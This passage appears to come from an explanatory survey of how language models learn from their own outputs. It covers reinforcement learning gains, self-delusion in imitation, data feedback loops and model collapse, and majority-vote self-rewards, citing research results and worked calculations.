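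Other studies have found abilities after reinforcement learning that the base model did not show. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes research by Liu and colleagues in which a prolonged training method called ProRL extended what a model could do on puzzles where the base model was weak. It also reports its own experiment, in which a model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems from a puzzle family called Manufactoria-HAS in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them.

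The length of training appears to partly explain these different results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. Training then continued for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy under a lenient marking scheme rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The paper describes this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

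The two sides also use the word "new" differently. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, training can only change the probabilities of answers that were already possible. It is reasonable to say that a model already had a solution it would produce once in 64 attempts. But if the solution would appear only once in a billion attempts, training that makes it routine has, for practical purposes, given the model a new ability.

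The finding of Yue and colleagues therefore describes the effects of particular training runs on particular models, not a general limit on reinforcement learning. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* notes that AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. Its search could find better moves than its network proposed, and training then taught the network to propose those moves.

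A language model that only samples its own answers has no such search, so it depends on some of those answers being correct. On the Manufactoria puzzles, a reward given only for complete solutions would have had almost nothing to reinforce at the start. The obstacle in that situation is the data the model's policy produces, and easier problems or partial credit can provide the first successes. The gradual loss of rarer correct methods comes mainly from the update rule and can continue even when the model succeeds often.

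## Treating one's own outputs as evidence

In the cases so far, the learner received accurate feedback about only some options or situations. A learner can also go wrong by treating something it produced as information about the world. It may draw a false conclusion from its own choice, or its developers may train it on data that contain its earlier outputs. A related mistake is to choose only tests whose results are bound to agree with a first guess. The results are genuine and the learner may interpret them correctly, but it learns little from them.

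### The prize-or-frog problem

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the false conclusion with an example of two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A developer trains a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

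The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, because the expert would have opened box 2 if the prize were there.

Now the developer lets the model choose. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

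P(prize in box 1 | open box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in it, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. These probabilities do not apply to a random choice. The model would have been equally certain of winning if it had picked box 2, although its chance is one half either way. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

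The correct calculation uses the do-operator, from the mathematics of causation. The expression do(a) means that something outside the usual chain of causes has set the action to a. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. To compute the effect of do(a), one removes the influence of the prize's location on the choice and leaves everything else as it was. The probability of opening box 1 is then some number q wherever the prize is, so

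P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. If a model opens a box, for example, what it finds inside is evidence, but its choice of that box is not.

The same mistake can outweigh real evidence when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, one of which pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a model imitates this expert and treats its own choices as the expert's, each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss then divides those odds by 3, so a losing play doubles them overall. After one loss, the probability that the machine is best rises from 20 to 33 per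 cent, when it should fall to 8 per cent.

The researchers ran each version three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it found the best machine in one run. In the other two, it chose one inferior machine in 19 and 14 of the 20 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run. Treating choices as interventions is equivalent to the Thompson sampling described earlier.

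Self-delusion occurs only when the expert's choices depended on information hidden from the model. If the model can see where the prize is, both calculations give the same answer, and if its observations nearly reveal the location, the answers differ only slightly. Treating the choice as evidence would also be correct if the choice determined the location, as when someone puts the prize in whichever box the model picks.

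More records of the expert do not help, because they all lack the same information. One remedy is to let the imitator act during training and have the expert give the right action at each step. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes another, in which the imitator explores and uses the data it collects to learn how to infer the hidden information.

### The padlock experiment

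In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) produced self-delusion in a small neural network. The network learned from records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the other five had random correct settings that only the experts knew. The experts flipped each incorrectly set switch once and the lock opened, so the network learned to expect success after such a sequence. It still expected success when it chose the flips itself, although it could only guess the settings of the five random ones.

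The researchers measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and the true probabilities of success, which is zero when the two match. It was 1.3863 after training on the experts' games. They then had the network play, marked the games in which it failed to find the code as failures, and trained it on these records, which reduced the divergence to 0.1773. The network learned to stop predicting successes that did not happen, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent because it still could not determine the last five settings.

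Training on its own outputs helped the system here because the records included the true result of each game. Ortega and colleagues describe a case in which a language model writes a large amount of text and developers add it to the training data without checking it against any true result. Retraining then only reinforces the model's existing errors.

Douglas and colleagues also found that a model can treat its own moves as evidence about how good a player is making them. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. When players choose at random, a third of the winners start with a diamond. A model that imitates these winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow that diamond with two more and win.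 It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest.

Retraining the model on games it has played and won corrects this. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy, provided the first policy gives every action some chance.

### Evidence from language models

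A language model receives its own earlier words in the same form as text written by anyone else. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. It bases its next prediction on a text that names Maxwell as the author. Such statements in the human writing it learned from usually came from people who knew who the author was.

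They left tests on full-scale language models to future work. Other experiments show that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, but do not establish that this inference is the cause.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1 per cent when they showed it. When they showed the answer without any advice, Gemma never changed it, although the answer contained no new information about the city. But Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer.

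In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "yes" or "no" into a model's own turn in a conversation, for example as its answer to whether chess is a sport. He measured how this changed the model's answer to a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The inserted word shifted later answers in 22 openly available models, and in each model, suppressing one pattern of internal activity removed at least 83 per cent of the effect. However, in the main version of the experiment, Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. The first answer helps define which adult the model is playing, so some consistency is reasonable.

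Past errors can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced their earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a system trained to continue text tends to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, the model would be inferring from past moves what kind of player to imitate, as in the card game.

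Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning gives less protection on harder problems, where an earlier attempt can suggest a method as well as a number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems, and told them to check the drafts first. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52 to 18 per cent but barely changed GPT-5's. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

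Most of these drafts came from other models, so the effect is not specific to a model's own outputs. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers. Taking the most common of several independent answers improved accuracy. *HalluHard* (2026) found that, in longer conversations, models repeated between 3.7 and 20.5 per cent of the incorrect references from their first reply.

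All these experiments used models released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried training models to correct artificial errors inserted into chains of reasoning, but this did little to help. The models often repeated their own mistakes even after identifying them. The artificial errors differed from the models' own, which the researchers think helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts works better.

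### Tests that can only agree with a guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two" when the rule is "any increasing numbers". Triples such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 fit both rules, so no number of them can show which is correct. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that triple fits the hidden rule but not the guess.

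In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to language models. In each game, a model had 45 rounds in which to state a guess, propose a triple and learn whether the triple fitted the rule. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, and ran 80 games for each of the eleven resulting configurations.

Every model configuration proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that did not. For every ten that fitted, the configurations proposed between 1.4 and 7.2 that did not. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was correct proposed 17.9 for every ten that fitted, and the others proposed 2.4. The models found the rule in 6 to 73 per cent of games, and those that tried to disprove their guesses more often tended to find it more often.

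This tendency explains only part of the difference in success. Written reasoning made all three Qwen3 models more successful, although they then proposed an even smaller share of triples that did not fit their guesses.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to take one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In "Dual goal", they told it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. The table shows the average share of games in which the models found the rule.

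| Models | No extra instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The instructions reliably helped only the models that wrote out their reasoning. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the first instruction, so that it would propose similar ones without the instruction. After this training, it did better on a different puzzle and on competition mathematics. With up to five retries after wrong answers, it solved 60 per cent of one set of problems, up from 33 per cent. A larger model improved from 73 to 80 per cent, but that gain could have been chance.

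As Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987, proposing a triple that fits one's guess can refute the guess if it is broader than the true rule. For example, if the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which guesses are seldom too broad, so their results may not carry over to problems where the first guess usually is.

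### Outputs that return as training data

Outputs can also mislead a later model through its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a service that tags photographs. Some users write their own tags and others accept the model's, and the next model learns from both. Suppose that two thirds of the healthcare workers in the photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, and that the pictures give no way to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most probable tag labels everyone a nurse. If it tags as many new photographs as there were old ones, the share tagged as nurses in the combined data rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

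A model that instead draws tags at random in proportion to their probability keeps the share at about 67 per cent on average. It is less accurate on individual photographs, with 56 per cent of its tags correct rather than 67 per cent.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the bias can grow. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can exceed that of its training data. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias never exceeds that of the human data by more than

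δ(m + k)/m.

Suppose the excess bias in the data settles at b. The model's excess bias is then at most b + δ, and its labels make up a share k/(m + k) of each new batch. For b to stay constant, it must equal (b + δ)k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m. Adding δ gives the limit on the model's excess bias, δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ if people supply half the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth, and there is no limit if they supply none.

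In one experiment, half the images showed dogs and a model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels. The share of images it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over many rounds, while its overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown. Retraining on partly synthetic labels can therefore make a model both more accurate and more biased.

A second experiment began with a much larger δ. In pictures of certain activities, 70 per cent of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90 per cent of them as women. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women had risen to 97 per cent, or 95 per cent when people supplied half the new labels. For activities in which most people were men, the share labelled as men rose.

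The method of choosing outputs also mattered for text. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per output when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The second increase exceeded the formula's limit. The proof did not cover beam search, because this method does not reproduce the proportions in the training data. Rewarding a model for giving the majority answer among its own outputs also favours what is already most probable.

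These results assume that human data stay the same and that all the model's outputs return to the dataset. In practice, people may publish only the outputs they like.

### Model collapse

Sampling preserves proportions on average, but chance can still remove rare content. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original data concerns an unusual topic, and each sentence a model writes has the same chance of mentioning it. If the model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the topic. If none does and the developer has discarded the original data, the successor has no record of the topic, and neither does any model trained on the successor's text.

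Model collapse is the progressive loss of information about real data when generative models train on the outputs of earlier ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) attributes the general framework to Shumailov and colleagues (2024). *SynthSentry* (2026) summarises evidence of collapse in image generators, worsening performance in programming models, and declining factual accuracy in language models whose text remains fluent.

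In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that these failures depend on replacing the old data. Earlier work on linear models had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. They proved that, for these models, the error stays below a fairly small constant if developers keep the real data and add each generation's synthetic data to it.

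Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The typical error of the estimate is 1 centimetre. The model then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate. If the next model computes its average from these instead of the old data, and later models do the same, each generation adds an independent error of the same size. The variances add up, so after 100 generations the error's variance is 100 and the typical error is 10 centimetres.

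If the data accumulate instead, the second batch is only half the dataset, the third is a third of it, and so on. The variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays below 1.3 centimetres. The estimate is still worse than the first one, because artificial heights contain no new information about real people. New real measurements would have improved it.

Accumulating data does not prevent collapse in every kind of model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir (2025) showing that accumulation prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions. The quality of the first model and the proportion of real data that developers retain also affect whether collapse occurs.

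Findings on mixing real and synthetic data conflict. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, remained stable when 90 per cent of the data in each round were fresh and real. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some studies found serious harm from a small share of synthetic data, others found that developers could reduce or avoid the harm, and a few found benefits from using synthetic data carefully.

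Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, while the 2026 review counts any decline in performance as synthetic data build up. By the first definition, the height estimate does not collapse when the data accumulate, even though it never regains its initial accuracy.

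## Rewards computed from the model's own answers

A developer who has questions but no answers can train a model on its own guesses. In pseudo-labelling, which Dong-Hyun Lee described for neural networks in 2013, a classifier labels new examples with its most confident guesses, and training continues as if these labels were correct. A related 2004 method by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio trains a classifier to be confident about unlabelled examples. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces a newer group of methods for language models back to this work. All these methods rely on confident guesses usually being right. When a confident guess is wrong, training on it strengthens the error, which researchers call confirmation bias. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) reports that language models trained this way often have the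 same problem.

The newer methods use self-rewards, which are training rewards computed from the model's own answers or confidence, with no outside check. These rewards cost little and work on questions nobody has answered yet.

### Training by majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. The program then scores 32 of these answers, giving a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round's pseudo-labels come from the updated model's answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers.

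After training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. On problems from another competition, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training, so it had learned to do more than repeat its original majority answers.

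At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right for only 37 per cent of the questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". Suppose ten answers to a question are all wrong, and one number appears twice while the other eight appear once each. The repeated number wins the vote, and the other eight answers get a reward of 0. They would also get 0 if they were checked against the correct answer, so eight of the ten rewards are correct.

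Lucky hits keep the training from reinforcing most wrong answers. But in this example, the only answer that training makes more likely is wrong, so a model can learn the wrong thing even when a high share of its rewards are correct.

### How the update sharpens a model

Reinforcement learning for language models often balances the reward against a penalty for changing the model too much. He and colleagues use this to derive what one round of voting would do if training found the best possible policy for that round's rewards. The new policy π′ maximises

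E[r] − β KL(π′ ‖ π),

where π is the current policy and r is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the current one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Under majority voting, r is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for every other. If the winning answer has probability p, its weight becomes p·e^(1/β), while the combined weight of the others stays at 1 − p. Its new probability is therefore

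p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β is 1, and a model gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. The common wrong answer wins the vote, so its weight becomes 0.4 × 2.718, or 1.087. The other answers have a combined weight of 0.6, so the new probability of the common wrong answer is 1.087/1.687, or about 64 per cent.

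| Updates | Winning wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The formula does not depend on whether the winning answer is right. If the right answer had started at 40 per cent, the same figures would show a rapid improvement.

Each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.7 in this example. Under Bayes' rule, an increase that large would require evidence 2.7 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. The vote only counts the model's existing guesses, so it adds no such evidence. The model that opened a box at random and became certain of a prize made a similar mistake.

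He and colleagues proved that repeated updates make the probability of the winning answer converge to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's best policy. The convergence is geometric, so the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each update. If every update reached the best policy, that total would shrink to e^(−1/β) of its previous size each time, or 37 per cent when β is 1. If each update covered only a tenth of the distance, it would shrink to about 94 per cent for the same β.

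In the limit, the model always gives the answer that won the first vote. It can still reach that answer by different chains of reasoning, in the same relative proportions as before training. Moving probability towards the answers a model already favours is called sharpening. A milder narrowing, described earlier for checkable answers, occurs when a model trained on correct rewards loses its rarer correct methods.

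To test the assumptions, the researchers trained a model on four problems separately, sampling 1,024 answers for each vote. On each problem, the same answer won every vote, and its share of the samples rose from between 7 and 15 per cent at the start to over 98 per cent after 50 steps.

With fewer samples, chance can change which answer wins. In the 40-to-30 example, the right answer would win the first vote about 37 per cent of the time with eight samples, 17 per cent with 64 and almost never with 1,000 (assuming that the other wrong answers are scattered and ties are broken at random). More samples therefore make the training more consistent, but here they also make the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to chance, which more samples reduce, from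 the error that remains when the answer that would win a vote with unlimited samples is wrong. This second kind of error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues compared training on majority votes with training on the true answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model trained on its own votes did as well as the one trained on true answers, or better. Later, its accuracy and the share of correct rewards both fell. The self-reward kept rising because the model's answers agreed with one another more and more, so a developer who could see only the self-reward would have thought that training was going well.

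The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for changing the model and the number of answers per question, for five types of self-reward. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but almost none prevented it. When the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

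The five types failed in different ways. The four that do not use votes are based on the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token (a word or part of a word).

| Self-reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
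| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Text became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Text became repetitive |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens but less than 0.00003 for a hundred, so a model can raise its reward by writing less. Using an average instead removes this advantage but rewards repetition, because once a model has begun to repeat a phrase, each further repetition is easy to predict and raises the average.

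Models also collapsed at different times. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had first been through supervised training kept more than 80 per cent of its rewards correct throughout the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using the time to collapse to choose which model to train. In their comparison, this test took less than a fifth as much generated text as training all seven on true answers.

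To test whether self-rewards correct errors on individual problems, researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward instead of votes. In 22 runs, training made the model more confident in its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

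### Losses that an average conceals

As in the earlier pass@k example, average accuracy can rise while a model loses its ability to solve some problems. Under majority voting, this can happen when a wrong answer wins the vote on a problem that the model sometimes solves.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem separately through majority-vote training. Across three models and two sets of problems, accuracy declined on 21.6 per cent of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7 per cent. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, although its average score on that test rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8 per cent. It already solved about three quarters of its problems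 reliably, so its votes mostly reinforced right answers.

On problems where the Llama model ended up favouring a wrong answer, the right answer often had a majority at first. It received about 58 per cent of the votes early in training, but almost none by the last third. The share of problems whose winning answer changed from one step to the next gave an early warning, and measuring it did not require the correct answers. This share rose while several answers competed and fell once one had taken over, shortly before average accuracy dropped. A fall does not show whether the answer that took over was right.

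The method uses this signal to reduce the rewards for unstable problems, give a small reward to common minority answers and often skip problems where a contested answer has become dominant. On the Llama model, these changes cut the share of problems on which the model got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. They slow the loss of right answers, but a method based only on the votes still cannot distinguish a right minority answer from a wrong one.

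### Three measures of biased rewards

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, distinguish three properties of self-rewards that could make training fail. The first is reward noise, the average difference between the rewards used in training and the correct ones:

noise = (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|,

where G is the number of answers, rᵢ is the reward for answer i and rᵢ* is the reward it would get from someone who knew the right answer.

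The second is policy–reward coupling, or how closely the rewards follow the model's own opinion. If r̃ᵢ is the reward that the model's own vote would give, then

coupling = 1 − (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|.

Under plain majority voting, the two rewards are identical and coupling is 1.

The third measures whether the errors lean towards over-reward (too much reward for wrong answers) or under-reward (too little for right ones). It takes the ratio of under-reward to over-reward and subtracts p/(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The subtracted term is the ratio expected if right and wrong answers were equally likely to get an incorrect reward, so a negative result means the errors lean towards over-reward.

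For example, suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, it gives the same wrong answer four times, the right answer three times and other wrong answers three times. The repeated wrong answer wins the vote, which produces four over-rewards and three under-rewards. On the second, the model is right eight times, so the vote is right and every reward is correct. Noise over all 20 answers is therefore 7/20, or 0.35. The ratio of under-rewards to over-rewards is 3/4. Since 11 answers are right and 9 are wrong, the expected ratio is 11/9, and the skew is 0.75 − 1.22 = −0.47.

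In real training, the three properties change together. To separate them, Tan and colleagues created 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on rewards they had deliberately corrupted. They started with correct rewards, flipped some to create noise, changed the balance between the two kinds of error, and made the rewards depend to varying degrees on the model's current predictions.

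More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same noise level, over-reward did more damage than under-reward, because it pushes the model towards wrong answers rather than just weakening the push towards right ones. Coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, which is consistent with the formula for p′.

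Another experiment corrected the rewards during ordinary majority-vote training on the same problems. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6 per cent accuracy. Correcting 10 per cent of the over-rewards raised this to 66.6 per cent, correcting half raised it to 83.1, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0. Correcting all the under-rewards instead raised it to only 74.8 per cent.

This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Under majority voting, rewards are wrong only when the vote is wrong. The winning wrong answer is then more common than the right one, so there are more over-rewards to correct than under-rewards. Removing the over-rewards in effect drops the questions on which the vote was wrong, because all their answers then have a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The model did best when it learned only from questions on which its vote was right,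 but selecting those questions required the true answers.

### Rewards from several models

Tan and colleagues tried to reduce coupling by using more than one model. In their main experiment, two copies of the same model train on different parts of the question set, so they gradually diverge. For each question, each copy writes eight answers, and a program pools all 16.

An answer's reward combines two scores. The first is 1 if the answer wins the pooled vote and 0 otherwise, and the second is the answer's share of the pooled answers. The first score gets more weight when confidence in the pooled vote is higher. Training uses fewer examples of the winning answer when the pooled answers are divided. After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model, which takes no more compute to run than the original.

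Suppose the first copy gives a wrong answer five times and the right one three times, while the second gives the right answer six times and the same wrong one twice. If the first copy voted alone, it would reinforce the wrong answer. When the two copies' answers are pooled, the right answer wins nine to seven. If the weight on the vote is the winner's share, 9/16, the right answer gets a reward of 0.81 and the wrong one 0.19. The actual method also adjusts the weight for each copy's confidence in its wording.

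The table shows the results for two tests. The arithmetic test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and an ensemble of four copies, and the competition test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an ensemble of two.

| Training | Arithmetic: average accuracy | Arithmetic: solved at least once in 16 tries | Competitions: average accuracy | Competitions: solved at least once in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 89.2% | 25.7% | 54.8% |
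| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Ensemble | 71.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 93.2% | 95.5% | 38.9% | 55.5% |

On the competition problems, the ensemble's average score was 6.2 per cent higher than that of the best other self-reward method (35.3) and 3.6 per cent lower than that of training on true answers. On arithmetic, it scored more than 20 percentage points below training on true answers. The arithmetic problems were newly created, so no model could have memorised them, but the competition problems may have been in the Qwen model's original training data. The narrow gap on the competition problems may therefore overstate how well the ensemble works, although the two tests also used different models.

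The columns for repeated tries show a drawback of sharpening. Before training, the small model solved 89.2 per cent of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 tries. Majority voting reduced this to 60.2 per cent, and the ensemble recovered only part of the loss.

Pooling answers can correct errors that only some copies make, but not errors they all share, and all the copies start from the same model. Even separately developed models have many errors in common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges.

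### Where self-rewards work

Sharpening is useful when a model is usually right but inconsistent. If the right answer already wins most votes, self-rewards make the model reliable on its first attempt, so it no longer needs many attempts and a vote. Zuo and colleagues found the largest gain on the easiest of the five MATH-500 difficulty levels, where accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent. On the hardest level, it rose from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent.

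The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained their small model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's self-reward kept rising while becoming less accurate. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

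A model may be able to become certain about a few dozen questions without changing much elsewhere. The model's policy moved less than half as far from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, after training on 32 problems as after training on 512. Similarly, training on the 40 problems of a single competition improved the model's results on both that competition and another, without a collapse.

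A model can improve even when it trains on wrong votes. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems selected because its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the votes. After the first 100 steps, none of the votes were right, and the model had become more certain of its errors. Its accuracy still rose on two sets of unseen competition problems.

In another test, they trained the model separately on six problems for which its most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The same two answers had also changed this way when the model trained on those problems directly, and its confidence already favoured the right answer in both cases, so they don't show how often such an improvement occurs.

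A model may pick up general habits from a question even when it learns the wrong answer. He and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributes the early gains from self-rewards to learning the correct output format. Some of the improvement that Zuo and colleagues report may have come from their model finishing answers that would previously have been cut off. The program cut off any answer at 3,072 tokens, and on the easiest MATH-500 problems the model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

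Training on a small dataset therefore doesn't make the model as a whole collapse, but the model can still learn wrong answers to individual questions. In the test with 32 wrong votes, it ended up confidently wrong about the questions it had trained on, which would be a serious problem for a user who needed those answers.

### Gains from random rewards

If training on wrong answers can help, a self-reward may succeed for reasons other than the information in the votes. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were correct, then measuring the gains on MATH-500.

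| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For using the required answer format | 13.8 |
| Assigned at random | 21.4 |
| For matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| For matching the majority vote | 27.1 |
| For matching the true answer | 29.1 |

Majority voting did only 5.7 points better than random rewards. Most of its apparent benefit on this model and test may therefore have come from something other than the votes.

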